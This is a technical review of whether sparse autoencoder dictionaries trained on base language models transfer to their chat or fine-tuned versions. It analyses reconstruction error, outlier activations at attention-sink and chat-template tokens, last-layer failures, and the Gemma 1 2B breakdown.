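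The native chat dictionaries reconstructed chat activations better than the base dictionaries in every case, despite having less training data. For lack of compute, Galichin and colleagues trained them on 0.5 billion tokens, a quarter of what they used for the base dictionaries. More training would probably have widened the gap.

Taken at face value, about two thirds of the cost comes from the text and one third from the weights. The split depends, however, on the order of the two changes. Write $F(m, t)$ for the base dictionary's FVU on model $m$ and text $t$. The total cost is

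$$F(\text{chat}, \text{conv}) - F(\text{base}, \text{web})$$

Galichin and colleagues changed the text first, so their figure for the weights is

$$F(\text{chat}, \text{conv}) - F(\text{base}, \text{conv})$$

One could equally change the weights first. Their effect would then be

$$F(\text{chat}, \text{web}) - F(\text{base}, \text{web})$$

The two figures for the weights may differ, because also changing the model may add less error when the dictionary already reconstructs conversations poorly.

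Calculating the second figure requires testing the chat model on ordinary text, which Galichin and colleagues did not do. Kissane and colleagues did, with older models. When they switched from the base to the chat model and kept the text the same (the Pile), the explained variance of their base dictionaries fell by 7 points in Mistral and 15 in Qwen1.5-0.5B, both well above 2 to 3 points. The studies differ in too many other ways to show that the order of the changes is responsible, but the earlier results do show that changing the weights alone can lower explained variance substantially.

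Also, other chatbots, not the tested model, wrote the replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M. A chat model's activations could differ more from the base model's when the chat model reads replies it would have written itself. Lieberum and colleagues used the model's own rollouts and found a clear gap in variance, even though both kinds of dictionary were trained on the same text.

### Conversations differ from web text in several ways

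The first change, from pretraining text to chat text, combines several differences, including length. He and colleagues trained their dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B on passages of 1,024 tokens and tested them on 166 long documents, cut off at 8,192 tokens. Over the last 1,024 tokens, the reconstruction error was 12% higher than on the training data, and the number of active latents rose from 50 to 55. A long conversation could therefore be harder to reconstruct just because it is long.

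How well a dictionary works also depends on the subject and language of the text. Lieberum and colleagues compared the increase in loss across parts of the Pile without changing the model. Their dictionaries did best on computer-generated mathematics problems and worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings. They suggest Europarl was worst because the training text was mostly English. A base dictionary could therefore do badly on a chat model's Finnish answers because of the language rather than the fine-tuning.

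These effects also make it risky to compare one model on web text with another on conversations, as He and colleagues did for a layer-15 dictionary with about 128,000 latents. With the same number of active latents, the dictionary raised the base model's loss by 0.162 on ordinary text and the chat model's by only 0.090 on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. These increases lower the typical probability of the correct next token by 15% and 9%.

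He et al. do not conclude that the dictionary suits the chat model better, because errors may matter less on the chat task. For instance, if the next word in a polite reply is easy to predict, the model may still predict it correctly from a moderately distorted activation. Running the base model on the same WildChat conversations would have separated the two explanations.

### Why Qwen2.5 loses almost nothing

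The Qwen2.5 models stood out in the tests by Galichin and colleagues because their base dictionaries got only slightly worse in every setting. If the reported 5% and 2 to 3% are averages over all six models, the degradation for Gemma 2 and Llama 3 must be about one and a half times those figures.

Galichin and colleagues attribute the result to Qwen's base models having been pretrained on a substantial amount of conversation data, which left fine-tuning less to change. This would explain why switching from the base to the chat model makes little difference. It explains less well why switching the text makes little difference, because the dictionaries were trained only on SlimPajama. A base model that handles conversations well could still represent them with directions that are seldom active on web pages, and the dictionaries would have had little chance to learn those.

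The measure itself, FVU, may be part of the reason. Delisle and Tan found that outlier activations dominate the variance in Qwen-2.5-7B even without the first token. Galichin and colleagues excluded the tokens that mark the start and end of a text but did not filter out other activations with large norms. If outliers remained in their Qwen2.5 data, FVU would mostly measure how well the dictionary reconstructs them, and much worse reconstruction of ordinary tokens would barely change it.

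The older Qwen1.5-0.5B somewhat supports this suspicion. Kissane and colleagues removed outliers before measuring it, and it showed the largest loss of variance of any transfer they tested. But the two generations also differ in training and size, so recomputing the Qwen2.5 scores without outliers would be a better test. If the loss stayed small, the pretraining explanation would look much stronger.

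### From the first layer to the last

Most transfer tests stop well before the end of the network. The deepest layer in the Gemma 2 9B comparison by Lieberum and colleagues is about three quarters of the way through. The "late" layers of Galichin and colleagues are nominally at the same depth, but in Gemma 2 2B this means layer 17 of 26, about two thirds. They found that base dictionaries reconstructed chat activations well at all three depths they tested.

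He and colleagues ran the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 WildChat conversations and spliced in base dictionaries of two sizes at each of the 32 layers. They found that neither the loss increase from splicing nor L0 was significantly higher, except with the two dictionaries at the last layer, just before the model's final normalisation. They do not explain this exception or give figures for it. They had no dictionaries trained on the chat model for comparison, so they could not have detected a moderate loss of quality at the other layers.

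Wang and colleagues included native dictionaries in their comparison and found a similar exception in a very different model, the diffusion language model Dream-7B. They trained base and chat dictionaries with identical settings on 150 million tokens of general text, at layers 1, 5, 10, 14, 23 and 27. They then spliced both into the chat model at a range of sparsity levels.

From layer 1 to layer 23, the base and chat dictionaries gave nearly identical results. At layer 27, the end of the network, the base dictionary raised the loss more than the chat dictionary did. The difference was much larger on rollouts, where the chat model generated 30 tokens in reply to instructions. Wang and colleagues conclude that the base model's directions at this depth leave out some that the chat model needs to follow instructions.

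They also ran the reverse test, splicing both dictionaries into the base model. The two dictionaries' effects on the loss followed very similar trends across layers, although their explained variance differed more clearly at layer 1.

The near-identical results up to layer 23 are strong evidence that transfer can work, but not that it works without any loss of quality. The paper computes explained variance without subtracting the mean, which makes any two dictionaries look more alike. The loss is also an odd measure of quality in Dream's early layers, where inserting a very sparse dictionary can improve the model's predictions. Training used only 150 million tokens, compared with the 2 billion that Galichin and colleagues used, and two inaccurate dictionaries can perform equally well because their shared errors outweigh their differences.

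Wang and colleagues tested no layers between 23 and 27, so transfer could start to fail anywhere in that range. In Llama-3.1-8B it fails only at the last layer. If Dream-7B is similar, researchers can reuse base dictionaries at almost every layer.

### Why the last layer might transfer worst

At the last layer, the residual stream has only one job left. The model normalises the vector and multiplies it by a matrix $U$, which gives a score for every possible token:

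$$\text{scores} = U \cdot \text{norm}(x^{(\text{last})})$$

Suppose fine-tuning hardly changes $U$ or the normalisation. Then the base and chat models can predict different tokens only if their last-layer vectors differ. After a user's question, for example, a base model may predict another question, while a chat model should begin an answer. Both could represent the question the same way at a middle layer and differ only in how later layers process it. By the last layer, the vector that the dictionary reconstructs must contain the whole difference in behaviour.

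This would explain why the break is worse on rollouts. The chat model is likely to write such text and the base model often is not, so the two models' vectors must differ in ways that matter for the prediction. The worse break on rollouts also fits the idea that a base dictionary pulls the chat model's activations back towards those of the base model. At the last layer, this pull would directly affect the predictions and should make them worse on rollouts.

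Fine-tuning could also cause small changes in every layer that add up along the residual stream. If this were the main cause, transfer should get steadily worse with depth, but neither Llama-3.1-8B nor Dream-7B showed such a decline. The differences between base and chat activations don't grow steadily with depth either. Galichin and colleagues ran their base and chat models on the same SlimPajama tokens and counted how often the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. The median share was 13.0% at the early layers, 17.1% at the middle layers and 12.7% at the late ones. They did not examine the last quarter of the network, where the differences might still grow quickly.

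Part of the effect may come from how it was measured. An error at a middle layer passes through many later layers, where it may have little effect or be partly corrected, while an error at the last layer directly changes the output scores. The same difference in reconstruction between a base and a chat dictionary could therefore produce a larger difference in loss at the last layer than at a middle one, even if the base dictionary's directions fit no worse there. Wang and colleagues describe the break at layer 27 in terms of loss, which doesn't show whether the directions really changed.

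A mismatch in the encoder's thresholds is less likely to be the main cause. He et al. used fixed thresholds, so a change in the length of the last-layer activations could make too many latents fire. But the TopK dictionaries that Wang et al. used always activate the same number of latents, and they failed at the same layer. Measuring the unexplained variance of base and chat dictionaries at each of the last few layers could separate the remaining explanations. If the gap between the dictionaries widens only in the loss, the lack of later layers is probably responsible. If it also widens in the variance, fine-tuning has changed the last-layer activations in ways that the base dictionary can't represent.

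### Attention, MLPs and larger models

All these results concern the residual stream. Each layer adds two outputs to it: one from attention, which moves information between tokens, and one from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Researchers also train dictionaries on these outputs, especially to trace how a model computes an answer. Lieberum and colleagues released base dictionaries for both outputs at every layer of two Gemma 2 models, but trained chat dictionaries only on the residual stream. Zhengfu He and colleagues also released dictionaries for both outputs in Llama-3.1-8B, but tested only their residual stream dictionaries on the chat model.

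Good transfer in the residual stream doesn't guarantee good transfer for the individual components that add to it. Suppose one MLP's output accounts for 4% of the residual stream's variance, and fine-tuning changes that output so much that a dictionary trained on it in the base model would miss half of its variance. That half is only about 2% of the residual stream's variance, so a base dictionary for the residual stream could miss all of it and still score well.

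The loss would be a poor guide to how well dictionaries for attention and MLP outputs transfer. Lieberum and colleagues found that these dictionaries raised the base model's loss less than residual stream dictionaries did, although they left roughly as much variance unexplained. The researchers suggest that a large error in one layer's output is only a small error in the residual stream, where the layers' outputs are summed. A base dictionary could therefore reconstruct a chat model's MLP outputs badly while hardly changing the model's predictions. A test of transfer would have to compare the variance the base dictionary leaves unexplained with that left by a dictionary trained on the chat model.

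The evidence is also limited by model size, since the largest chat model in any of these tests has 9 billion parameters. Lieberum and colleagues trained base dictionaries for three layers of Gemma 2 27B, the largest model in this well-studied family, but did not test them on its chat version.

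## Why do special tokens break transfer?

The good transfer results for Mistral and Qwen exclude roughly one token in 500. On those tokens, the base dictionary's squared error is more than 100,000 times its error on ordinary tokens. Most carry little meaning. They include some newlines and the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, which many models expect at the start of a text. Chat models add a different problem, because the markers that separate conversation turns hardly ever occur in the text that base dictionaries learn from.

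### Why a few vectors are so large

In an attention layer, each token collects information from itself and the tokens before it, using weights that must add up to 1. An attention head that finds nothing relevant still has to put its weight somewhere, and many heads put most of it on the first token, making that token an "attention sink". *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) argues that sinks are useful because they keep the model from mixing information between tokens too much. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that the first token is a natural sink because every later token can attend to it and no other token can change it. A BOS token in first position therefore has the same vector at a given layer whatever text follows.

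That vector is very large. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that a few of its coordinates account for nearly all of its length. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest coordinate has a magnitude of about 2,600, compared with a median of 0.2. The large values always occur in the same two of the model's 4,096 coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or newline. They appear suddenly at layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32.

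Sun and colleagues tested what the large values do by changing four of them at the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero destroyed the model's ability to predict text and cut its average accuracy on five tasks from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their averages over 100 texts had almost no effect. So the model depends on these values, but they carry almost no information about the text and work like a constant that the model adds during attention. When Sun and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model with such a constant built into its attention layers, the large values never developed.

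Attention compares a query from the current token with a key from each token it can see, then collects values from the tokens whose keys match. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that when the first token is a sink, its vector is huge but its keys and values are small. Its keys still attract attention because they point in nearly the same direction as other tokens' queries. Because its values are small, a head that attends to the first token adds very little to the residual stream.

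The affected tokens differ between models. In LLaMA2-13B, only the first token has massive values, while in Mistral-7B, Sun and colleagues also found them at delimiters and at words such as "of". The affected tokens can also depend on whether and where the text has a BOS token. According to *House of Cards* (2024), the large values in Mistral-7B are at the first full stop if there is no BOS token, at the BOS token if it comes first, and at both if the BOS token comes after the first full stop. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that two Gemma 2 models have large values only when the text includes a BOS token. Changing whether the tokenizer adds a BOS token can therefore add or remove the worst tokens in an evaluation.

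### The tokens that the first transfer study excluded

Kissane and colleagues rescaled the activations to a fixed average length and counted those longer than a threshold. For Mistral, the average was 64 and the threshold was 200. They used the same 100,000 tokens of the Pile as in their main test.

| Model | Share of tokens above the threshold | Which tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B, base | 0.05% | All BOS |
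| Qwen1.5-0.5B, chat | 0.17% | 29% BOS, 71% others in the first ten positions |
| Gemma 1 2B, base | 0.19% | All BOS |
| Gemma 1 2B, chat | 0.19% | All BOS |
| Mistral-7B, base | 0.19% | 63% BOS, 26% first newline, 11% paragraph marks |
| Mistral-7B, chat | 0.22% | 53% BOS, 46% newlines |

Multiplying the two columns shows that the base and chat models differ only in their outliers at tokens other than BOS. BOS outliers are equally common in both members of each pair, at 0.05% of tokens in Qwen and 0.12% in Mistral. The Qwen chat model also has outliers on another 0.12% of tokens, at early positions where no vector in the base model passes the threshold. In Mistral, outliers other than BOS rise from 0.07% of tokens in the base model to 0.10% in the chat model.

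Fine-tuning thus leaves most outliers in place but can add some. Sun and colleagues also found that the large values kept largely the same positions and sizes in the chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral-7B. In Mixtral-8x7B, however, newline tokens lost their large values after fine-tuning.

### Results with the outliers included

Kissane and colleagues also ran the base-to-chat test on the Pile without excluding any tokens.

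| Chat model and dictionary | Outliers | L0 | Squared error | Explained variance | Increase in loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, native | Excluded | 101 | 1,054 | 69.2% | 0.08 | 99.01% |
| Mistral, native | Included | 101 | 1,054 | 69.4% | 0.08 | 99.01% |
| Mistral, base | Excluded | 126 | 1,327 | 60.9% | 0.10 | 98.85% |
| Mistral, base | Included | 170 | 724,350 | 32.2% | 0.14 | 98.38% |
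| Qwen, native | Excluded | 27 | 198 | 76.1% | 0.43 | 95.75% |
| Qwen, native | Included | 28 | 198 | 76.2% | 0.43 | 95.73% |
| Qwen, base | Excluded | 18 | 344 | 59.2% | 0.24 | 97.64% |
| Qwen, base | Included | 46 | 67,934 | −160.2% | 0.70 | 93.08% |

Including outliers doesn't affect the native dictionaries, so a dictionary can learn to reconstruct them. This is fairly easy because the outlier vectors hardly vary between texts. The base dictionaries fail badly on the same tokens. For Qwen, the base dictionary surprisingly gives a lower loss than the native one when outliers are excluded, but it harms the chat model's predictions more when they are included.

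The Mistral figures allow an estimate of the error on a typical outlier. If 0.22% of tokens are outliers and the error on the other tokens stays at 1,327, then

$$\text{error per outlier} \approx \frac{724{,}350 - 0.998 \times 1{,}327}{0.0022} \approx 3.3 \times 10^8$$

The square root, about 18,000, is the length of the error vector, compared with about 64 for an ordinary Mistral activation. The same calculation for Qwen gives about $4 \times 10^7$ per outlier.

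The explained variance looks too high for errors of this size. Both Mistral dictionaries reconstruct the same activations, so the total variance is the same. The base dictionary's squared error is nearly 700 times the native one's, yet the share of variance it leaves unexplained is only about twice as large (67.8% against 30.6%). These percentages can't be the average error divided by the average variance. They would make sense if Kissane and colleagues scored each token separately and averaged the scores, which limits how much a few tokens can affect the result.

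On that reading, the base dictionary's error vector on a Mistral outlier is about 11 times as long as the outlier's distance from the mean, so the dictionary's output is many times too long.

### How a small change becomes a large error

Fine-tuning probably changes the outliers very little relative to their size. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a course project, compared a Gemma and a Mistral base model with versions fine-tuned for code and mathematics. The average cosine similarity between base and fine-tuned activations at the first token was close to 1 for both pairs. Applying the base dictionaries still caused the same numerical problems that Kissane and colleagues had encountered, and the project had to filter out outliers.

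A small relative change matters because the outlier vectors are so long. If fine-tuning turns an outlier of length 1,500 slightly, so that the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is 0.999, the two vectors are 67 apart. That is more than the length of an ordinary activation in Mistral.

The encoder can turn this shift into a much larger error. In a ReLU dictionary like those Kissane and colleagues trained, latent $i$ fires when $w_i \cdot x + b_i$ is positive, where $w_i$ is its encoder row and $b_i$ its offset. For the base and chat models' outliers, $x_b$ and $x_c$,

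$$w_i \cdot x_c + b_i = \left(w_i \cdot x_b + b_i\right) + w_i \cdot (x_c - x_b)$$

1. During training, the base dictionary learned to reconstruct $x_b$ with few latents. The first term is therefore negative for nearly all of them.
2. Fine-tuning adds the second term, which grows with the absolute size of the change.
3. The offsets suit ordinary activations, so a large enough second term pushes many latents above zero at once.
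4. Each of these latents adds its decoder direction to the output, and the sum can be much longer than the outlier itself.

The L0 figures support the third step. Including the outliers raises the base dictionary's average L0 from 126 to 170 on Mistral and from 18 to 46 on Qwen. If the outliers account for the whole rise, about 20,000 latents fire on each Mistral outlier and about 17,000 on each Qwen outlier, which is roughly half of the Qwen dictionary's 32,768 latents. Roughly half would be expected to fire if the offsets no longer mattered and each latent fired whenever its encoder row happened to point towards the vector rather than away from it.

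Measurements show that the base dictionaries produce huge errors on outliers and activate far more latents when outliers are included, but it is a conjecture that a slight turn of the vector causes this. Outliers at new positions could also contribute, since the base dictionary never saw any at those positions in Qwen. They can't be the only cause, because Kissane and colleagues found that the chat dictionary also failed on some outliers of the Qwen base model, all of them BOS tokens. Measuring the error separately for each kind of outlier would show how much each cause contributes.

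A TopK dictionary can't fail in quite this way, because it never activates more than $k$ latents, but it may have a different weakness. Delisle and Tan found that, on an outlier, their TopK dictionaries for three models used about 63 of the 64 active latents to rebuild its dominant direction. Many of these latents point only partly along that direction, and their other components cancel out. Removing a single latent disrupts this cancellation and harms the model's predictions. A shifted outlier might disrupt it too, but Delisle and Tan did not test fine-tuned models.

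### How the damage reaches other tokens

Splicing in the base dictionary at the outliers raises Qwen's average loss by a further 0.46. The outliers are 0.17% of tokens, so if the whole increase came from predictions made at them, the loss there would have to rise by about 270. Guessing at random among Qwen's roughly 150,000 possible tokens gives a loss of only about 12. Nearly all the increase must therefore come from predictions at other tokens, which the outliers can affect only through attention.

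For Mistral, the same calculation gives a rise of about 18 per outlier, compared with about 10 for random guessing. This also suggests the damage spreads, but the estimate is rough because the underlying difference in loss is only 0.04 and the published losses have two decimals.

Nearly every later token attends to an attention sink, so a bad reconstruction there can affect the whole text in every layer after the splice. The vector's direction matters most, because each layer rescales the vector before computing keys and values. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) tested this in a Llama-based speech model, where sink tokens in the middle of the input point in nearly the same direction as the BOS token. Rotating them away from that direction removed both the sink and the large activations, and rotating an ordinary token towards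 it created a new sink.

It is less clear why Mistral's loss recovered stays at 98.4% even though the squared error rises more than 500-fold. The reconstruction may be far too long but still point roughly the right way, in which case the rescaling would remove most of the error. In Qwen, the direction may have changed more. Comparing the directions of each outlier and its reconstruction would test this. Until then, the Mistral result shows only that a dictionary can get an outlier's length badly wrong without ruining the model's predictions.

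Outliers are unlikely to explain why transfer broke down at the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B and Dream-7B. They disrupt transfer only if the large values are present and later attention layers spread the resulting errors. Sun and colleagues found that these values shrink in the last few layers, and no attention layers follow the last one.

### Tokens that mark the turns of a conversation

A chat template wraps each message in special tokens that mark who is speaking and where the message ends. Pretraining data contains few or none of these tokens, so a dictionary trained on a base model has had little chance to learn latents for them.

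Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) made the closest measurement in *Breaking the Block*. They trained all their dictionaries on chat models, so their comparison isolates the effect of the training text and doesn't test transfer between models. They trained one set on the Pile, a second on conversations joined into blocks of 2,048 tokens, and a third on the same conversations processed one at a time, and used about 41 million tokens for each dictionary. They then measured the squared error at special tokens in 5,000 new conversations and reported it as a base-2 logarithm, so a difference of 1 means a factor of two.

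| Training text | ReLU dictionary | JumpReLU dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 5.20 | −4.00 |
| Conversations joined into blocks | 1.51 | −8.07 |
| Conversations processed separately | 0.65 | −9.76 |

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, training on blocks of conversations instead of the Pile cuts the error at special tokens by a factor of 13 for the ReLU dictionary and 17 for the JumpReLU one. Processing the conversations separately brings the total reduction to factors of 23 and 54. A dictionary trained without chat formatting can therefore be very poor at template tokens even when it was trained on the same model it is used on. A base dictionary also lacks chat formatting in its training text, and fine-tuning has changed the model's weights as well.

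Special tokens remain harder to reconstruct even when the dictionary is trained on suitable text. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the dictionary trained on separate conversations had a squared error at special tokens about five times the average over all tokens. Splicing it into the model also changed predictions at special tokens about 22 times as much as the all-token average, measured by KL divergence, although the change was small in absolute terms.

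Li and colleagues measured absolute error, which is larger for longer vectors even if the dictionary reconstructs them equally well in relative terms. Outliers could therefore account for part of the difference. In Qwen's chat format, the first token is a template marker, so the same token can be both a template marker and the attention sink. Separating the two problems would require results for template markers in later positions.

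### What masking leaves out

Researchers commonly exclude special tokens from their evaluations, but they use different criteria. Kissane and colleagues used a threshold on activation length. The course project did too, which removed 0.24% of activations in Gemma and 0.7% in Mistral. McDougall and colleagues excluded padding tokens and start- and end-of-sequence tokens when they averaged their results for Gemma Scope 2. The base-to-chat comparison in *Feature Drift* also excluded start and end tokens.

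Masking tokens by name can miss many outliers. Removing only BOS tokens would leave 47% of the outliers in the Mistral chat model and 71% in the Qwen chat model. A threshold on activation length catches outliers wherever they occur. Delisle and Tan tried thresholds of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length on Qwen Scope, a public set of dictionaries for Qwen models. Each removed only about 0.8% of activations at the early and middle layers they tested. Before filtering, the unexplained share of the variance outside the dominant direction was 92 to 220 times the overall unexplained share. After filtering, the two were almost equal.

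Some papers don't say how they treated special tokens when evaluating a dictionary. *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) reports that its dictionary for DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, explains 84.2% of the variance with an L0 of 85. Its evaluation section gives the number and length of the test sequences but doesn't explain how special tokens were handled. Delisle and Tan found that most of the variance in Llama-3.1-8B, from which the reasoning model is derived, comes from the first token. The same score could therefore describe a good or a mediocre dictionary, depending on whether the first token was counted.

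The loss also depends on how masked tokens are handled during splicing. If the experimenter keeps the original activations at those positions, the loss measures how well the dictionary works on ordinary tokens. If they splice in the reconstructions but leave those positions out of the average, damage that spreads through attention still raises the loss on other tokens. Two papers that both report masking special tokens could therefore be measuring different things.

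Whether masking is reasonable depends on what the dictionary is for. Reading which latents are active on ordinary words doesn't alter the model, so a bad reconstruction at the BOS token does no harm. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) used a base dictionary to measure how strongly a chosen latent fires in models fine-tuned on preferences. It excluded special tokens, early template positions and positions where the same token appears in many prompts. But anyone who replaces activations throughout a text has to handle the outliers, either by keeping the original vectors or by briefly training the dictionary further on the chat model.

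Template tokens are harder to exclude because they may influence how a chat model answers. Li and colleagues amplified latents linked to special tokens while a model answered 1,010 instructions. Moderate amplification improved the answers, but strong amplification made them repetitive. Some of the latents specific to chat models also fire mainly on template tokens. Masking these positions could therefore hide a base dictionary's failures where the chat model differs most from its base. Reporting the error separately for ordinary tokens, outliers and template markers would keep those failures visible and requires no extra training.

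## Why did transfer fail on Gemma 1 2B, and can failure be predicted?

Excluding outlier tokens was enough to make transfer work in Mistral and Qwen, but not in Gemma 1 2B, the third pair that Kissane and colleagues tested in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (2024). They trained a dictionary with 32,768 latents at layer 9 of each Gemma model and tested both dictionaries on the Pile, again excluding outliers.

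| Dictionary | Model | L0 | Squared error | Explained variance | Clean loss | Spliced loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (native) | Chat | 60 | 302 | 79.1% | 3.13 | 3.19 | 99.4% |
| Base (transferred) | Chat | 219 | 40,534 | −1,499% | 3.13 | 10.12 | 25.3% |
| Base (native) | Base | 39 | 80 | 77.6% | 2.11 | 2.56 | 95.6% |
| Chat (transferred) | Base | 6,928 | 855,916 | −266,213% | 2.11 | 98.30 | −832% |

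The native dictionaries work well, so neither model is unusually hard to reconstruct. Guessing at random among Gemma's 256,000 tokens gives a loss of 12.45, the same as zero-ablation. The chat model does only a little better than random guessing with the base dictionary, and the base model does far worse than random with the chat dictionary, giving almost no probability to the correct tokens.

The base dictionary performed even worse on chat text. On the chat model's answers to Alpaca instructions, it raised the loss from 0.32 to 19.45, while the native dictionary raised it to 0.72. On the instructions, the base dictionary raised the loss from 6.43 to 46.40.

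These errors are too large to come only from content the dictionaries missed. Kissane and colleagues scaled the activations to an average length of about 45, so a dictionary that always returned zero would have a squared error of roughly 2,000. The base dictionary's error on the chat model is about 20 times as large, and the chat dictionary's error on the base model is about 400 times as large. Both dictionaries must be adding long vectors that have little to do with the input.

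It is less clear how many tokens are affected. An average L0 of 6,928 out of 32,768 latents means the chat dictionary activates too many latents on at least a fifth of the base model's tokens. The base dictionary's L0 of 219 could come from as little as 1% of the chat model's tokens, if each activated half the latents. Some long vectors probably remained in the test, since the cut-off was more than six times the average length for Gemma, compared with about three times for Mistral. The median error per token would show whether the base dictionary fails everywhere or only on a few tokens whose errors spread through attention.

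### What the difference in weights explains

Kissane and colleagues attribute the failure to an unusually large difference between the weights of the two Gemma models. They credit the finding to Tom Lieberum, who shared a chart comparing Gemma with other fine-tuned models. A later paper, *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026), puts numbers on such differences. It divides the size of the change by the size of the original weights:

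$$\epsilon = \frac{\|W_{\text{chat}} - W_{\text{base}}\|_F}{\|W_{\text{base}}\|_F}$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The average is 0.006 for Mistral-7B v0.3, 0.045 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.049 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.110 for Llama-3.2-3B. The paper reports that the change shrank by an order of magnitude from Gemma 1 to Gemma 2. If that applies to the 2B models, the average for Gemma 1 2B would be around 0.5, so fine-tuning would have changed the weights by about half their size.

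This fits the transfer results. On Gemma 2 2B, Farrell and colleagues found that a base dictionary harmed the chat model's predictions barely more than the base model's, so the failure does not affect the whole Gemma family. Galichin and colleagues also found good transfer in a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. If this was Llama-3.2-3B, a base dictionary can still work after a change of 0.110. But there are no transfer results for models with changes between 0.110 and roughly 0.5, so dictionaries could start to fail anywhere in that range.

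The weight difference can't explain why one direction failed so much worse than the other. The distance between the base and chat weights is the same in both directions, yet the squared error was 21 times larger when the chat dictionary was applied to the base model. A single number for the whole model also doesn't show where the weights changed. Only the embedding and the layers before layer 9 affect the activations in this test, so a large change in later layers would be irrelevant.

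It also doesn't explain why the weights differ so much. A commenter on a later transfer study, a self-described former Google employee, guessed that the company had distilled Gemma 2B, or trained it to imitate a larger model. The base and fine-tuned versions may then have learned separately from two similar teachers. If this conjecture is right, Gemma 1 is not an ordinary case of fine-tuning. The two versions would still need some common origin, because their weights differ by about 0.5 on the scale above, while unrelated weight matrices of equal size differ by about 1.4. The commenter also inferred a common origin, because the two models' activations were still fairly similar.

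### Fine-tuning for mathematics and code

*Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a course project by Kutsyk, Mencattini and Florea (2024), prompted this comment. It studied MetaMath, a version of Mistral-7B v0.1 fine-tuned on mathematics problems, and a version of Gemma 1 2B fine-tuned on Python code. It used public dictionaries trained on the base models, at layer 8 for Mistral and layer 6 for Gemma. The cosine in the table is between each fine-tuned model's activations and its base model's on the same tokens.

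| Model | Mean activation cosine | L0 | Clean loss | Increase in loss | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | – | 83 | 1.78 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| MetaMath | 0.965 | 90 | 1.94 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 1 2B, base | – | 54 | 2.65 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Python fine-tune | 0.669 | 85 | 3.29 | 4.21 | −10.27 |

The dictionary does almost no extra harm to MetaMath's predictions, though it explains 10 points less variance. On the Python model it fails, with a squared error more than 11 times the variance of the activations. Another sign of failure is that nearly all of the dictionary's latents fire at least once on the Python model, while about 48% never fire on the Gemma base model.

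The Python model was fine-tuned from the Gemma chat model, so it is two rounds of fine-tuning away from the base model, while MetaMath is only one. Kissane and colleagues had already shown that the first round breaks transfer, and the Python training may have added little or nothing. The comparison is therefore not good evidence that fine-tuning on code disrupts a model more than fine-tuning on mathematics. Running the same dictionary on the intermediate chat model would have separated the effects of the two rounds.

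Kutsyk and colleagues also tested on general text, using about 256,000 tokens from each dictionary's training data. This keeps the text constant but leaves out the kind of material these models were built to handle. The MetaMath result therefore doesn't show how well the dictionary reconstructs activations while the model solves a mathematics problem, where the unfamiliar text could add to the error.

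### Weight distance, activation cosine and activation length

Kutsyk and colleagues suggest that the weights or the similarity of the activations could predict whether a dictionary will transfer. The length of the activations might also predict this. In the table, $x_b$ and $x_f$ are the activations of the base and fine-tuned models on the same token.

| Predictor | Calculation | What it requires |
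|---|---|---|
| Weight distance | $\lVert W_f - W_b\rVert_F \,/\, \lVert W_b\rVert_F$, averaged over the model | Both sets of weights, but no text |
| Activation cosine | $x_b \cdot x_f \,/\, (\lVert x_b\rVert\,\lVert x_f\rVert)$, averaged over tokens | Running both models on the same text |
| Activation length | Average $\lVert x_f\rVert$ divided by average $\lVert x_b\rVert$ | Running both models, ideally on the same text |

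Activation length mainly predicts how many latents will fire. In a Gemma Scope discussion post, *The L0 of the SAE does not quite match*, ShayanShamsi reported applying a base dictionary with a nominal L0 of 68 to the Gemma 2 9B chat model. In the one prompt shown, 5,245 latents had activations above 1 on the first token, compared with an average of about 105 on later tokens. Google's team replied that this was expected because chat models generally have longer activations.

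In Gemma 1, however, the directions of the activations must have changed too, because a difference in length can't explain the failure. If the chat model's activations were simply longer, the base dictionary would fire more on the chat model and the chat dictionary would fire less on the base model, as happened in Mistral. Instead, both dictionaries fired far more on the other model than on their own. L0 rose from 39 to 219 for the base dictionary and from 60 to 6,928 for the chat dictionary.

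Cosine similarity captures changes in direction, and it put the two domain fine-tunes in the right order. For vectors of equal length $r$, it also has a simple meaning:

$$\|x_f - x_b\|^2 = 2r^2(1 - \cos\theta)$$

At the MetaMath average of 0.965, the squared size of the change is 7% of the squared length of the activation, compared with 66% at 0.669. Even a dictionary that missed the whole change in MetaMath would capture most of each activation, so the moderate fall in explained variance is unsurprising.

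A high cosine similarity between base and fine-tuned activations can be misleading if all of a model's activations share a large constant part. If the average activation accounts for 75% of the squared length and fine-tuning replaces the rest with unrelated directions, the cosine would still be about 0.75. Subtracting each model's average activation first would make the measure more sensitive to the variation that a dictionary has to explain.

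Two or three pairs of models are too few to establish a threshold for any of these measures. Any cut-off between 0.67 and 0.96 would separate MetaMath from the Python model, and the two also differ in family, size, layer and number of fine-tuning steps. Kutsyk and colleagues call activation similarity an unproven heuristic. Transfer can work despite a low cosine on some tokens, since Galichin and colleagues found good transfer in models where the cosine fell below 0.9 on more than a tenth of tokens.

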